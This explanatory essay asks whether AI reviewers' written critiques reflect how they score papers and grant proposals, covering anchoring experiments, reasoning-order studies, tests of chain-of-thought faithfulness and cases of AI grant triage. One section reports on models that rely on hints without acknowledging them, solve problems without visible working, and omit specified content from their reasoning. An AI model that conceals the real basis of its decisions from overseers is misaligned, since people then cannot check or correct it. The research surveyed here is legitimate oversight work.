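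The influence of style and length is also harder to detect in a critique than that of author affiliation. Researchers can search thousands of reviews for "MIT", but a reviewer impressed by confident prose may call the method rigorous, and one impressed by padding may call the analysis thorough. Reviewers also give these reasons when a paper's method or analysis merits a high score, so a keyword search can't separate the two cases.

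## Which comes first, the score or the critique

A keyword search can find a university's name in a critique, but it can't show whether the reviewer settled on a score first and then looked for reasons. To test that, experimenters have to intervene in the review. They can suggest a score before the reviewer starts, ask for the score and the reasons in a different order, or change the reasons and see whether the score changes too.

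### Suggesting a score in advance

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang suggested scores to models reviewing 98 health research papers. The papers came from a UK university's internal assessment, modelled on the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades university research. Two to four specialists had written reports on each paper and scored it from 1 to 4. The rounded average of their scores served as the reference score.

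Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-405B reviewed the papers with and without a suggested score. In the prompt, the researchers attributed this score to a specialised model that had screened the paper, and asked the reviewer to depart from it only on substantial evidence. The researchers actually chose the score themselves. In one condition they always supplied the specialists' score, and in another they tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn on every paper.

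When Llama-405B received the specialists' score, its own score matched theirs in 84.4% of reviews, up from 63.9% without a suggestion. Accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt, by between 6 and 20 percentage points. The models had been given the correct score, and any tendency to follow it would have raised their accuracy, so these gains aren't evidence of better judgement.

The runs with all four numbers measure that tendency more directly. Llama-8B's final score matched the suggested one in 31.89% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. Preiss and Yang conclude that the model did not simply copy, which is right, but 31.89% needs a baseline. A reviewer that ignored the suggestions and gave a paper a 3 every time would still match once in four tries, so ignoring them completely produces a match rate of exactly 25%. If a reviewer copies the suggestion in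 a share k of cases and ignores it in the rest, then:

match rate = k + (1 − k) / 4

A match rate of 31.89% gives a k of about 9%. The highest match rate among the other models and prompts was 48.38%, which gives a k of about 31%. A suggestion can also influence a score without being copied. For example, a suggestion of 1 might lower a score from 4 to 3. The correlation reflects these partial shifts too, and its square implies that the suggestion accounted for about a tenth of the variation in Llama-8B's final scores.

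Llama-8B was also unstable. Without a suggested score, it agreed with the specialists in 144 of 294 reviews across three sampling settings. When it reviewed the same papers with the specialists' score in the prompt, 51 of those 144 correct scores became wrong, while 69 of the 150 incorrect ones became right. Because it lost a third of its correct scores even with the correct answer in the prompt, it probably changes many scores for no particular reason. Some of the 69 corrections would likely have happened in any second review, but the study didn't repeat the reviews without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many. Llama-405B was steadier, with 76 of its 106 wrong scores becoming right and 16 of its 188 right ones becoming wrong.

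### How the critiques changed with the scores

Preiss and Yang analysed Llama-8B's critiques in most detail. They used a classifier to label sentences as strengths, weaknesses, mixed or neutral, then subtracted the share of weaknesses from the share of strengths. Among papers the model had originally underrated, this balance rose by a median of 0.125 when the new score matched the specialists' and 0.022 when it stayed too low. In a 24-sentence review, a rise of 0.125 is equivalent to three neutral sentences becoming praise, and 0.022 to about half a sentence.

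Overrated papers showed the opposite pattern. Their critiques contained less language about novelty and world-leading work when the score came down to the specialists' level, and slightly more when the score stayed too high.

Part of this pattern is to be expected, because the researchers sorted the reviews by whether the score had moved, and in any rerun a higher score would usually come with a kinder critique. But the experimenters had added the suggested score, and it came before both the critique and the final score. The most natural reading is that a score supplied in advance can shape the critique that follows.

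How the suggestion affected the review is less clear. The prompt asked for a report on originality and then an originality score, did the same for significance and rigour, and ended with an overall report and an overall score. The suggestion may have led the model to write more favourably, which then raised the score. Or the model may have adopted the suggested score first and written text to match. Both would produce the same review. The order is even harder to determine because the model had already given three scores before it began the overall report.

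Comparing the AI reviews with the specialists' reports gives a hint about which comes first. Another model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the points in the specialists' reports and judged whether each AI review covered them, with 1 for full coverage and 0.5 for partial coverage. For overrated papers, average coverage of the points against the paper was 0.240 in reviews whose scores came down to the right level and 0.204 in reviews whose scores stayed too high. For underrated papers, average coverage of the points in the paper's favour was 0.761 in reviews whose scores rose to the right level and 0.787 in reviews whose scores stayed too low.

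So the reviewers could reach the specialists' lower score while giving hardly any more of the specialists' reasons. On method and rigour, the corrected reviews covered fewer of the specialists' criticisms, 0.102 against 0.160. If finding the right weaknesses had lowered the scores, coverage should have been clearly higher in the corrected reviews. The figures are consistent with the reviewers lowering their scores because of the suggestion and finding other reasons to match. The reviewers may also have found real weaknesses that the specialists hadn't mentioned. The researchers did not check Qwen's coverage judgements against human ones.

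### Anchors that work without a critique

Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later judgment anchoring. In the classic demonstration, people who had seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations, while those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in eight models that scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In the anchored condition, the prompt described each text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark of 4.

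Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.706 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.3-70B's average fell by 0.025 points. The prompt asked for the score before the rationale, so if a model answers directly, its rationale can't have caused the drop. An earlier score can therefore change a later one without a critique in between.

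The fact that a text had failed before may have affected the new scores more than the previous score itself. The anchored prompt included both the previous score and an attempt count. When the researchers examined the probabilities that two models gave to each score, adding both pieces of information made a large difference, but changing the previous score within the failing range made little. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect. An AI reviewer that rescores a revised paper with its old score still in the prompt would be in a similar situation.

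### Asking for the reasons first

If the critique drives the score, the order in which the model writes them should matter. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table gives average scores over ten trials for three of the model versions they tested.

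| Model version | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The June version of GPT-4 was about two points harsher when it wrote its reasons before the score, although its reasons were similar in both orders. This fits the idea that reasons written first influence the score, but the newer GPT-4 showed no such effect. The newer version did score almost a point higher when the prompt asked for reasons after the score than when it asked for none. The wording of the request must have caused that difference, because the reasons were written after the score. Wording may also explain part of the two-point gap. The gap between the two orders also shrank when the researchers removed a set of special scoring rules from the prompt.

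The best recent evidence comes from question answering. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared the two orders using two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which judged whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria. A larger model then checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques and verdicts were more consistent when the verdict came first. Putting the verdict first also gave the most accurate judgements in five of the eight, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models.

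Contrary to the view that consistency is a sign of faithfulness, the critiques agreed with the verdicts more often when they were written afterward and so could not have influenced them. This is probably because a model that has already printed "True" only has to justify it, whereas a model that writes the critique first may raise points on both sides and then have to weigh them. The paper suggests that a weak judge's mistaken critique can also lead it to a wrong verdict.

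In both studies, writing the reasons first tended to make judges harsher. The 2026 judges passed more answers when they gave the verdict first, including more that deserved to fail. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also supports asking for the score first. When OLMo2-32B graded short texts, it agreed better with human annotators if it gave the score before the explanation. The researchers then dropped the explanations, which cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10.

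No one seems to have published the same comparison on paper reviews. It would take little compute, but it would need a baseline of repeated critique-first reviews, since two such reviews of the same paper differ even when the order stays the same. It would also be less informative about a model that reasons before it writes its response.

### Editing the written reasoning

A more direct approach is to change the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering models' written reasoning or cutting it short. An unchanged answer suggests the model did not need the missing or altered text.

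Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, sharpened this kind of test by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. The task closest to reviewing is grading chemistry answers. The model marks six to eight weighted statements about a student's answer as true or false, then gives the score they add up to. The researchers flip some of the marks and ask for the score again. Because the rule is fixed, each edited set of marks has exactly one correct score.

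The researchers first measured how often a model's answer followed from its own text, and then how often it followed from both that text and the edited version. On three of four datasets, the second figure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average across 12 models. Part of that gap arises because a model has to succeed twice to pass the second test. A model that followed each version 80% of the time, with independent errors, would follow both only 64% of the time. Comparing the rate for the original text with the rate for the edited text is fairer, as in the table for the three largest models.

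| Model | Grading: own text | Grading: edited text | Fact-checking: own text | Fact-checking: edited text | Tracing code: own text | Tracing code: edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 81% | 74% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 86% | 85% | 60% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 83% | 45% | 12% | 74% | 17% |

When grading, these models followed an edited checklist at least as often as their own. They followed edited text less often when checking facts, and the two Qwen models followed it far less often in the code task. A likely reason is that a model can ignore the text when it can get the answer from the input. Without any checklist, the 12 models averaged 82% accuracy on fact-checking but only 27% on grading, so they needed the checklist more for grading.

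Reviewing a paper probably makes it easy for a model to choose a score without using its written critique. A model can score a paper without writing a critique at all, and no fixed rule converts weaknesses into a number. When Somov and colleagues had a program compute the answer from the model's text, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 points in most cases. A conference could try computing scores from the text of reviews, but the points rubric described earlier worked that way and moved scores further from human ratings.

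The models also followed edits that introduced errors more readily than edits that corrected them. If AI reviewers behave similarly, the score may not fully recover when a person deletes a false criticism from a draft review. Telling a model that someone might have edited its text, and that it should trust the edited version, helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training was more effective. After Qwen3-8B was trained on pairs of responses, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, the share of grading cases in which it followed both versions rose from 52% to 73%.

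AI judges can disregard a stated standard as well as a stated reason. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, and although their quality was checked manually, a few may not have been true opposites. Even so, the models clearly judged many responses on something other than the criterion in the prompt.

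Somov and colleagues tested only open-weight models, mostly small ones, and switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning. Their results may not hold for frontier models that reason at length.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant a hint in the question, much as the cue tests did with author details, and leave the reasoning alone. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models often relied on such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to foxxelabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*.

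As with author affiliation, a hint may have had its effect through the written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it, but someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed that effect.

### Whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

An explanation might be useful even if it isn't a causal record. If "the baselines are weak" truly accounts for a score of 3, a reader should be able to predict that stronger baselines would raise the score. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations in this way, using questions about short passages instead of papers. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and tried to predict the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this with and without the model's explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The usefulness of an explanation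 is the difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

| Explanation shown to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 points | 18.4 points | 22.3 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 points | 9.9 points | 14.7 points |

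Explanations written after the answer were the least useful of the three. The predictor did much better when given the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer. Hong and Roth found that sentence by altering the passage and watching the output, then inserted it into a fixed template without any explanation from the model.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help predict that answer without revealing much about how the model works. Hong and Roth gave a predictor one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers, compared with 24.0 points on Llama's own. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any of the models' answers, and the rest was specific to Llama.

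A critique may help a reader predict how a revised paper will score because it describes the paper well, but reveal little about the particular reviewer. Researchers could check for this by testing whether a reviewer's critique predicts that reviewer's later scores better than another reviewer's critique of the same paper does.

### What visible reasoning reveals in 2026

Many current models write out long reasoning before the review begins, but reading it may not reliably show when the score first appears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the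 institute had anticipated.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

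A model that can do so much work without writing it down can probably form an opinion of a paper before writing anything about it. Reviewing differs from competition mathematics, and a model that can decide early may not do so. Still, a score that appears only at the end of long reasoning is weak evidence that the model decided on it there.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model's visible reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output. The paper reports that this improved predictions of models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks and made the reasoning affect the output more often. An AI reviewer trained this way would be easier to study, but there seems to be no published example.

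### The critique-swap test

The most direct test would be to change an AI reviewer's critique, leave the paper unchanged, and have the same model score the paper again. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which the researchers edited human reviews of 508 accepted ICLR papers. GPT-4o then acted as a meta-reviewer, reading the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply and giving an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers tried three output formats, and the table shows the average change in score.

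| Edit to the human reviews | Overall score only | Brief justifications as well | Separate score for each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed to "strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| False criticisms added | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| Hostile tone added | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

The stated recommendation had a large effect when GPT-4o gave only an overall score, and almost none when it had to score each quality separately. False criticisms never lowered the average. Scores also rose when the researchers damaged the paper or the authors' reply, so the result does not establish that GPT-4o likes false criticism. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may prefer its own prose, since it had written the edits. Having it rewrite the same reviews without adding false criticisms would have shown how much of the rise came from that preference. The experiment tested how a model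 weighs other people's opinions, which may differ from how it uses its own critique.

A proper critique-swap test could run as follows:

1. A model reviews the same paper many times, writing the critique before the score. The experimenters pick a harsh critique and a mild one and remove any explicit recommendation from both.
2. They start a fresh run with the paper and one of the critiques in place, as if the model had just written it, and let the model write only the score. They repeat this many times with each critique.
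3. They do the same with smaller edits. One version lacks the most serious weakness, and a control version has different wording but the same judgements.
4. They repeat the whole procedure on many papers and average the differences.

The number of runs depends on how noisy the scores are. To detect a difference of δ points on a single paper with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly this many:

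n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 16 runs per version with the half-point deviation that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found for most of their models, and about 98 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's deviation of 1.24 points. Those deviations come from complete reviews with a new critique each time, so reusing the same critique should reduce them if the critique affects the score.

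Suppose a reviewer's scores for a paper have a variance of 0.25 when it writes a new critique for each score, and an average variance of 0.05 when it scores repeatedly from a fixed critique. Then 80% of the variance in its scores depends on which critique it wrote. If the average variance with a fixed critique were also 0.25, differences between its critiques would have no effect on its average score.

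The swap could also settle the question that Preiss and Yang's experiment leaves open. Experimenters would collect critiques that a model wrote after seeing a suggested score of 2 and after seeing a suggested score of 4, then show the model each critique with each suggested score. The average final scores in this table are invented.

| Suggestion in view when scoring | Critique written after a suggestion of 2 | Critique written after a suggestion of 4 |
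|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Changing both the suggestion and the critique raises the score by 0.8. Changing only the critique raises it by 0.6, and changing only the suggestion raises it by 0.2. In this example, most of the suggestion's influence passes through the critique. If the 0.6 and 0.2 were swapped, the model would mostly be following the suggestion directly.

Researchers would still disagree about which result counts as faithful. For Somov and colleagues, a model is faithful if its decision changes when its intermediate text changes. Tapwal and colleagues cite a definition that points the other way. With X as the evidence, r as the decision and e as the explanation, it requires:

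Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

Once the evidence is fixed, the explanation should not affect the decision. A reviewer that bases its score on the critique it has just written would fail this condition whenever its critiques vary between runs, but it would pass Somov and colleagues' test. A reviewer that reaches its score internally and then reports its reasons accurately would meet the condition but fail the test. If swapping the critique doesn't change the score, experimenters would also have to change the paper to tell an accurate report from a post-hoc rationale.

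Models that reason before answering are harder to test. Such a model may reread the paper, reject a swapped critique and base its score on its new reasoning. Experimenters would have to control that reasoning too, and Somov and colleagues note that most closed models don't let them. For now, the test is easiest to run on open-weight models with reasoning switched off, but many of the strongest AI reviewers run on closed models such as GPT-5.5.

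## AI assessment of grant proposals

If an AI reviewer misjudges a paper, its author can submit it to another conference within months. A grant applicant may have to wait much longer for another suitable call, and often can't do the work in the meantime. Yet at least one UK research network has already let an AI tool reject proposals by itself.

### The CRANE call

CRANE, a network of UK cybersecurity researchers, is funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its call for pilot projects (CRANE, 2026) offered up to about £580,000 in total, in grants of at most £50,000 each. Proposals were due on 31 July, and CRANE planned to announce the outcomes by 11 September.

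CRANE warned applicants in the call that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the members of an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for an online talk in June 2026, CRANE told applicants only that it might use AI in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations".

On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person read them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE agreed to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

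In its call, CRANE promised that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, and it gave the panel the job of identifying proposals that were not fundable. An applicant could reasonably have expected a person to look at every proposal. CRANE could argue that it kept to the wording of the call, since a panel still makes the final ranking decisions, though only for the surviving half. The research topics CRANE invited included how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output.

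CRANE's call set no cutoff score and did not promise applicants written reasons. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the triage or the reassessment. Neither the call nor the page shows which tool CRANE used, what reasons rejected applicants received or whether those reasons matched any scores.

An outsider checking whether the tool's critiques matched its decisions would need its critique and score for each proposal, and the rule that turned scores into rejections. CRANE committed to keeping a record of its decision-making until March 2030, so some of this material may still exist. Even a perfect match would show only that the critiques and decisions were consistent. To test whether the critiques drove the scores, someone would have to run the tool again on altered proposals.

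The reassessment could still show how many good proposals the tool rejected. For a fair comparison, the new reviewers would have to score all the proposals without knowing which half had failed. Otherwise the earlier rejections could anchor their scores, as happened when the LLM judges scored texts described as failed revisions.

### How well models rank proposals

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 2,267 recent applications to EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council. The researchers tested six open-weight models, which a funder can run on its own computers without sending confidential proposals to an outside company. Individual scores were inaccurate, so the researchers averaged them and converted them to ranks. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with varied prompts.

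They measured agreement with a rank correlation. If no two proposals tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of proposals and d is the difference between a proposal's two ranks. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

UKRI usually assesses proposals in two stages. Reviewers first write reports, and a panel then compares the proposals. The table gives the average correlations for both stages. The last column uses these correlations to estimate how many proposals in one judge's top fifth would fall in the other judge's bottom half, assuming that scores follow bell curves.

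| Who is compared | Rank correlation | Top-fifth proposals in the other's bottom half (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 | 36% |
| Gemma and one reviewer | 0.19 | 39% |
| Two panellists | 0.38 | 28% |
| Gemma and one panellist | 0.14 | 42% |
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 50% |

At the reviewing stage, Gemma was only slightly worse than another human at predicting a reviewer's ranking. The gap is small partly because reviewers disagree with each other, since more than a third of the proposals one reviewer ranks in the top fifth would fall in another's bottom half. Panellists agreed with each other much more than with Gemma. Part of their agreement may come from reading the same reviewers' reports, which would somewhat bias the comparison against Gemma.

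Gemma's correlation with the average of a proposal's reviewers was higher, at 0.26. This isn't evidence that Gemma beats a human reviewer, because the human correlation of 0.24 is with a single other reviewer. Averaging several reviewers removes some of their individual noise, so almost any judge will agree better with the average.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores could help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, replace one human reviewer or check for bias. They consider the correlations too weak for AI to replace experts on the final panel.

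The number of strong proposals a funder loses depends heavily on how many it rejects. On the same bell-curve assumption, using a tool with a correlation of 0.26 to reject the bottom tenth would remove about 4% of the proposals in the reviewers' top fifth. Rejecting the bottom fifth would remove about 10%, and rejecting the bottom half about 35%. The study therefore offers some support for a small cut, but very little for one as large as CRANE's.

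These figures may not apply to CRANE's tool, which could have been better or worse than Gemma. The largest models in the study had only 32 billion parameters. Current frontier models are much more capable and may rank proposals better, but they can't agree closely with human reviewers, because the reviewers barely agree with one another.

### Averages with no matching critique

Gemma's best result came from averaging, which makes the score harder to explain. Suppose one run's score has a correlation of r₁ with a human score, and any two runs have a correlation of q with each other. The average of m runs then has this correlation with the human score:

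r_m = r₁ × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)q))

If r₁ is 0.15 and q is 0.5, averaging ten runs raises the correlation to 0.20. Averaging a thousand would raise it only to 0.21, because averaging removes the noise that differs between runs but keeps any error they share, such as a bias toward fashionable topics.

Each run might produce a critique that explains its own score perfectly, but none of these critiques was written to explain the average. Suppose ten runs score a proposal on a scale from 1 to 6. Six miss a problem with the timetable and give the proposal a 5, while the other four call the timetable unrealistic and give it a 2. The average is 3.8, which might put the proposal in the rejected half.

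A funder could send the applicant the critique whose score is closest to the average. Here that would be one of the critiques with a 5, so the applicant would receive a rejection with a favourable review that leaves out the timetable problem that lowered the average. The funder could instead ask the model to write a new critique to go with the average of 3.8. That critique would be a post-hoc rationale by design, and might describe the timetable as "somewhat ambitious", which none of the ten runs concluded.

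Merging the ten critiques would include the timetable problem but hide how much the runs disagreed. It would be more honest to tell the applicant that four of the ten runs called the timetable unrealistic and that those runs scored the proposal three points lower. This would not prove that the timetable caused the difference, because the prompts varied in this study and one wording might have made the model both stricter about timetables and harsher overall.

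Ranking proposals by their average scores makes each outcome also depend on the other proposals in the round, which a critique of a single proposal cannot explain. A proposal with an average of 3.8 may succeed in a weak round but fail in a strong one. Human panels also average scores and rank proposals, but a funder can pass on each reviewer's report, and the panel can explain what decided a close case. A funder using a system that averages ten runs could similarly release all ten critiques and scores, so that applicants could see how they differed.

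### Scores from titles and summaries

A critique can also discuss parts of a proposal that contributed little to the score. *Can Large Language Models evaluate grant proposal quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to score applications from a well-known Swedish dataset. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had used that dataset in 1997 to show that reviewers of medical fellowships favoured applicants with ties to the committee, and men over equally productive women.

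The model's scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.33, when the model was given only titles and summaries. Adding more of the application did not improve the correlation. The best result therefore can't reflect an assessment of detailed methods, which were not included in the input.

If a model is given only the summary and writes that the sampling plan is sound, the claim may be a guess based on a sentence in the summary, or just something that reviews of good proposals usually contain. A model given the full application could write accurately about the sampling plan, but the Swedish result gives no reason to think that this would bring its score closer to the human one.

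That doesn't prove the model ignores methods when it can read them. It may have weighed them differently from the Swedish reviewers, or the extra text may have made its scores noisier. The reviewers themselves may have relied largely on the topic and summary. Chance could also explain a modest advantage, because the original study had only 114 applicants. Even if the new analysis used all of them, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.48.

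The human scores are also a questionable target. If they partly reflect sexism and personal connections, a model that matched the scores perfectly would reproduce both, and its critiques probably wouldn't mention either.

An experimenter could directly test whether a proposal's methods affect an AI reviewer's assessment. The experimenter would replace a sound sampling plan with an unworkable one, keep the title and summary the same, and check whether the critique and the score change.

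### Faults planted in real proposals

Researchers ran a broader version of this test on six real EPSRC proposals. They defined 42 kinds of fault across six aspects of quality, including clarity and impact. Each kind could be added to any proposal, much as other experimenters planted flaws in papers. This allows up to 252 faulty versions, each with a known difference from the original.

The researchers compared a baseline reviewer with two more elaborate designs. One reviewed the proposal section by section. The other, a "Council of Personas", had a model take on several roles to imitate the range of views on an expert panel.

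Section-by-section review detected the faults best, while the council did no better than the baseline. All three designs missed most of the clarity faults. Section-by-section review may have done best because a reviewer working on a single section has less text to attend to. The council's personas run on the same model, so they are likely to miss the same faults even if they sound different, which would explain why averaging their reviews did not help.

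Section-by-section review also did best on scoring, which is a separate test because a reviewer can report a fault without deducting points for it. A funder that wants to use both the score and the feedback therefore needs to check whether the reviews that detected each fault also gave lower scores. Good averages on both tests wouldn't show this, because the detections and the lower scores could come from different reviews.

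The clarity result is awkward for funders because human reviewers often penalise a proposal they can't follow, while a language model may be able to work out the intended meaning and not penalise it. If so, the model's score would measure something slightly different from theirs, and the applicant wouldn't learn from its critique that people will find the proposal confusing.

Six proposals are a small sample. Adding many faults to each one shows more about how reviewers respond to different faults, but not about how they respond to different kinds of research. Larger tests are hard to arrange because proposals contain unpublished ideas and so are kept confidential.

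### Screening with a human check

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona takes a more cautious approach than CRANE did. Its algorithm screens for immature biomedical proposals before peer review and, as Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer explain, suggests their removal to a human overseer. A person can then reinstate a flagged proposal.

*When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a news story, gives figures for one funding round. The foundation used three algorithms trained on past applications to identify proposals with little chance of success.

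| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
| Flagged by the algorithms | 122 |
| Reinstated by two human reviewers | 46 |
| Rejected after the human check | 76 |
| Sent to specialist peer review | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

The human reviewers reinstated 38% of the flagged proposals, so they were not just approving the algorithm's choices. The foundation rejected about 11% of all applications at this stage, compared with half at CRANE. Failing to flag a weak proposal is also less serious in this design, because specialists then review it and the foundation loses only some of their time.

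The foundation's justification is that the rejected proposals had no chance of selection. That is hard to verify, because only 5.3% of the proposals sent to peer review won funding. Even if the 76 rejected proposals had been as good as the rest, only about four would have succeeded.

The 46 reinstated proposals are a partial check on the algorithm. If several won grants, it was discarding good work. If none did, the evidence in the algorithm's favor would be weaker than it looks, since 46 average proposals would all fail about 8% of the time. A better check would be to send a random sample of flagged proposals to peer reviewers without telling them about the flags.

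High agreement with past decisions would not be enough either. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* warns that an algorithm may agree with earlier reviewers because it has copied their biases. For example, an algorithm that measures readability could disadvantage applicants who are not native English speakers.

The human check also makes the overseer responsible for the reasons. An algorithm that only estimates a proposal's chances writes no critique that could be faithful or unfaithful to its score, but an overseer who reads the proposal and finds it immature can give the applicant reasons. However, the overseer knows that the algorithm flagged the proposal and may look harder for faults because of it. The written reasons would then leave out part of what led to the rejection. Adding some unflagged proposals to the pile, without marking which are which, would show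 how often overseers reject those too.

MIT Solve runs competitions for social ventures. Its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an AI tool that estimates the probability that an application will pass screening and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". MIT Solve's *The future of grant making* reports that AI was most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with funding priorities.

The reasons for rejecting a proposal as ineligible are much easier to verify than the reasons for rejecting it as lacking novelty. If a call is open only to projects in Kenya and an AI tool rejects a project in Peru, anyone can confirm the project's location and the rule. There is no comparable rule for novelty, and a critique that cites a lack of it may have had little to do with the score.

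### The argument over AI triage

The practical case for triage is that funders have too many proposals to review. Researchers at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and University College London found that applications across 12 funders rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that the increases ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80% in seven years.

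AI probably accounts for part of the growth in proposals, since it makes them quicker to write, but the timing alone can't show how much. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter finances and fewer opportunities have also increased competition for some grants. Whatever the cause, every extra proposal takes up reviewers' time, even if it has almost no chance of being funded.

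Supporters can also argue that human reviewing is already close to a lottery. In KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, Petr Knoth, a member of a team testing AI roles in grant review, blames reviewer fatigue for "lottery-like outcomes". The low correlation between reviewers in Thelwall and colleagues' study supports his point. If two people disagree about as much as a person and a model do, replacing one of several reviewers with the model may reduce accuracy only slightly and save a lot of work.

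That is a good argument for adding an AI score to a mix of human ones, but a weaker one for letting AI reject proposals alone. Different people tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when a funder averages their scores. A single tool can apply the same mistaken preference to every proposal in a call, and to every call that uses it. If reviewers can't tell most proposals apart, a funder could also draw lots among the eligible ones. A lottery would reject more good proposals than a moderately accurate tool would, but the funder could tell applicants exactly why they lost.

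Wrong rejections can have lasting effects. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores were nearly identical but fell on opposite sides of a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, those just above the threshold received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because those below were less likely to apply again. An inaccurate critique could make this worse by persuading an applicant to abandon a good project, or to spend a year fixing a weakness that had no effect on the score.

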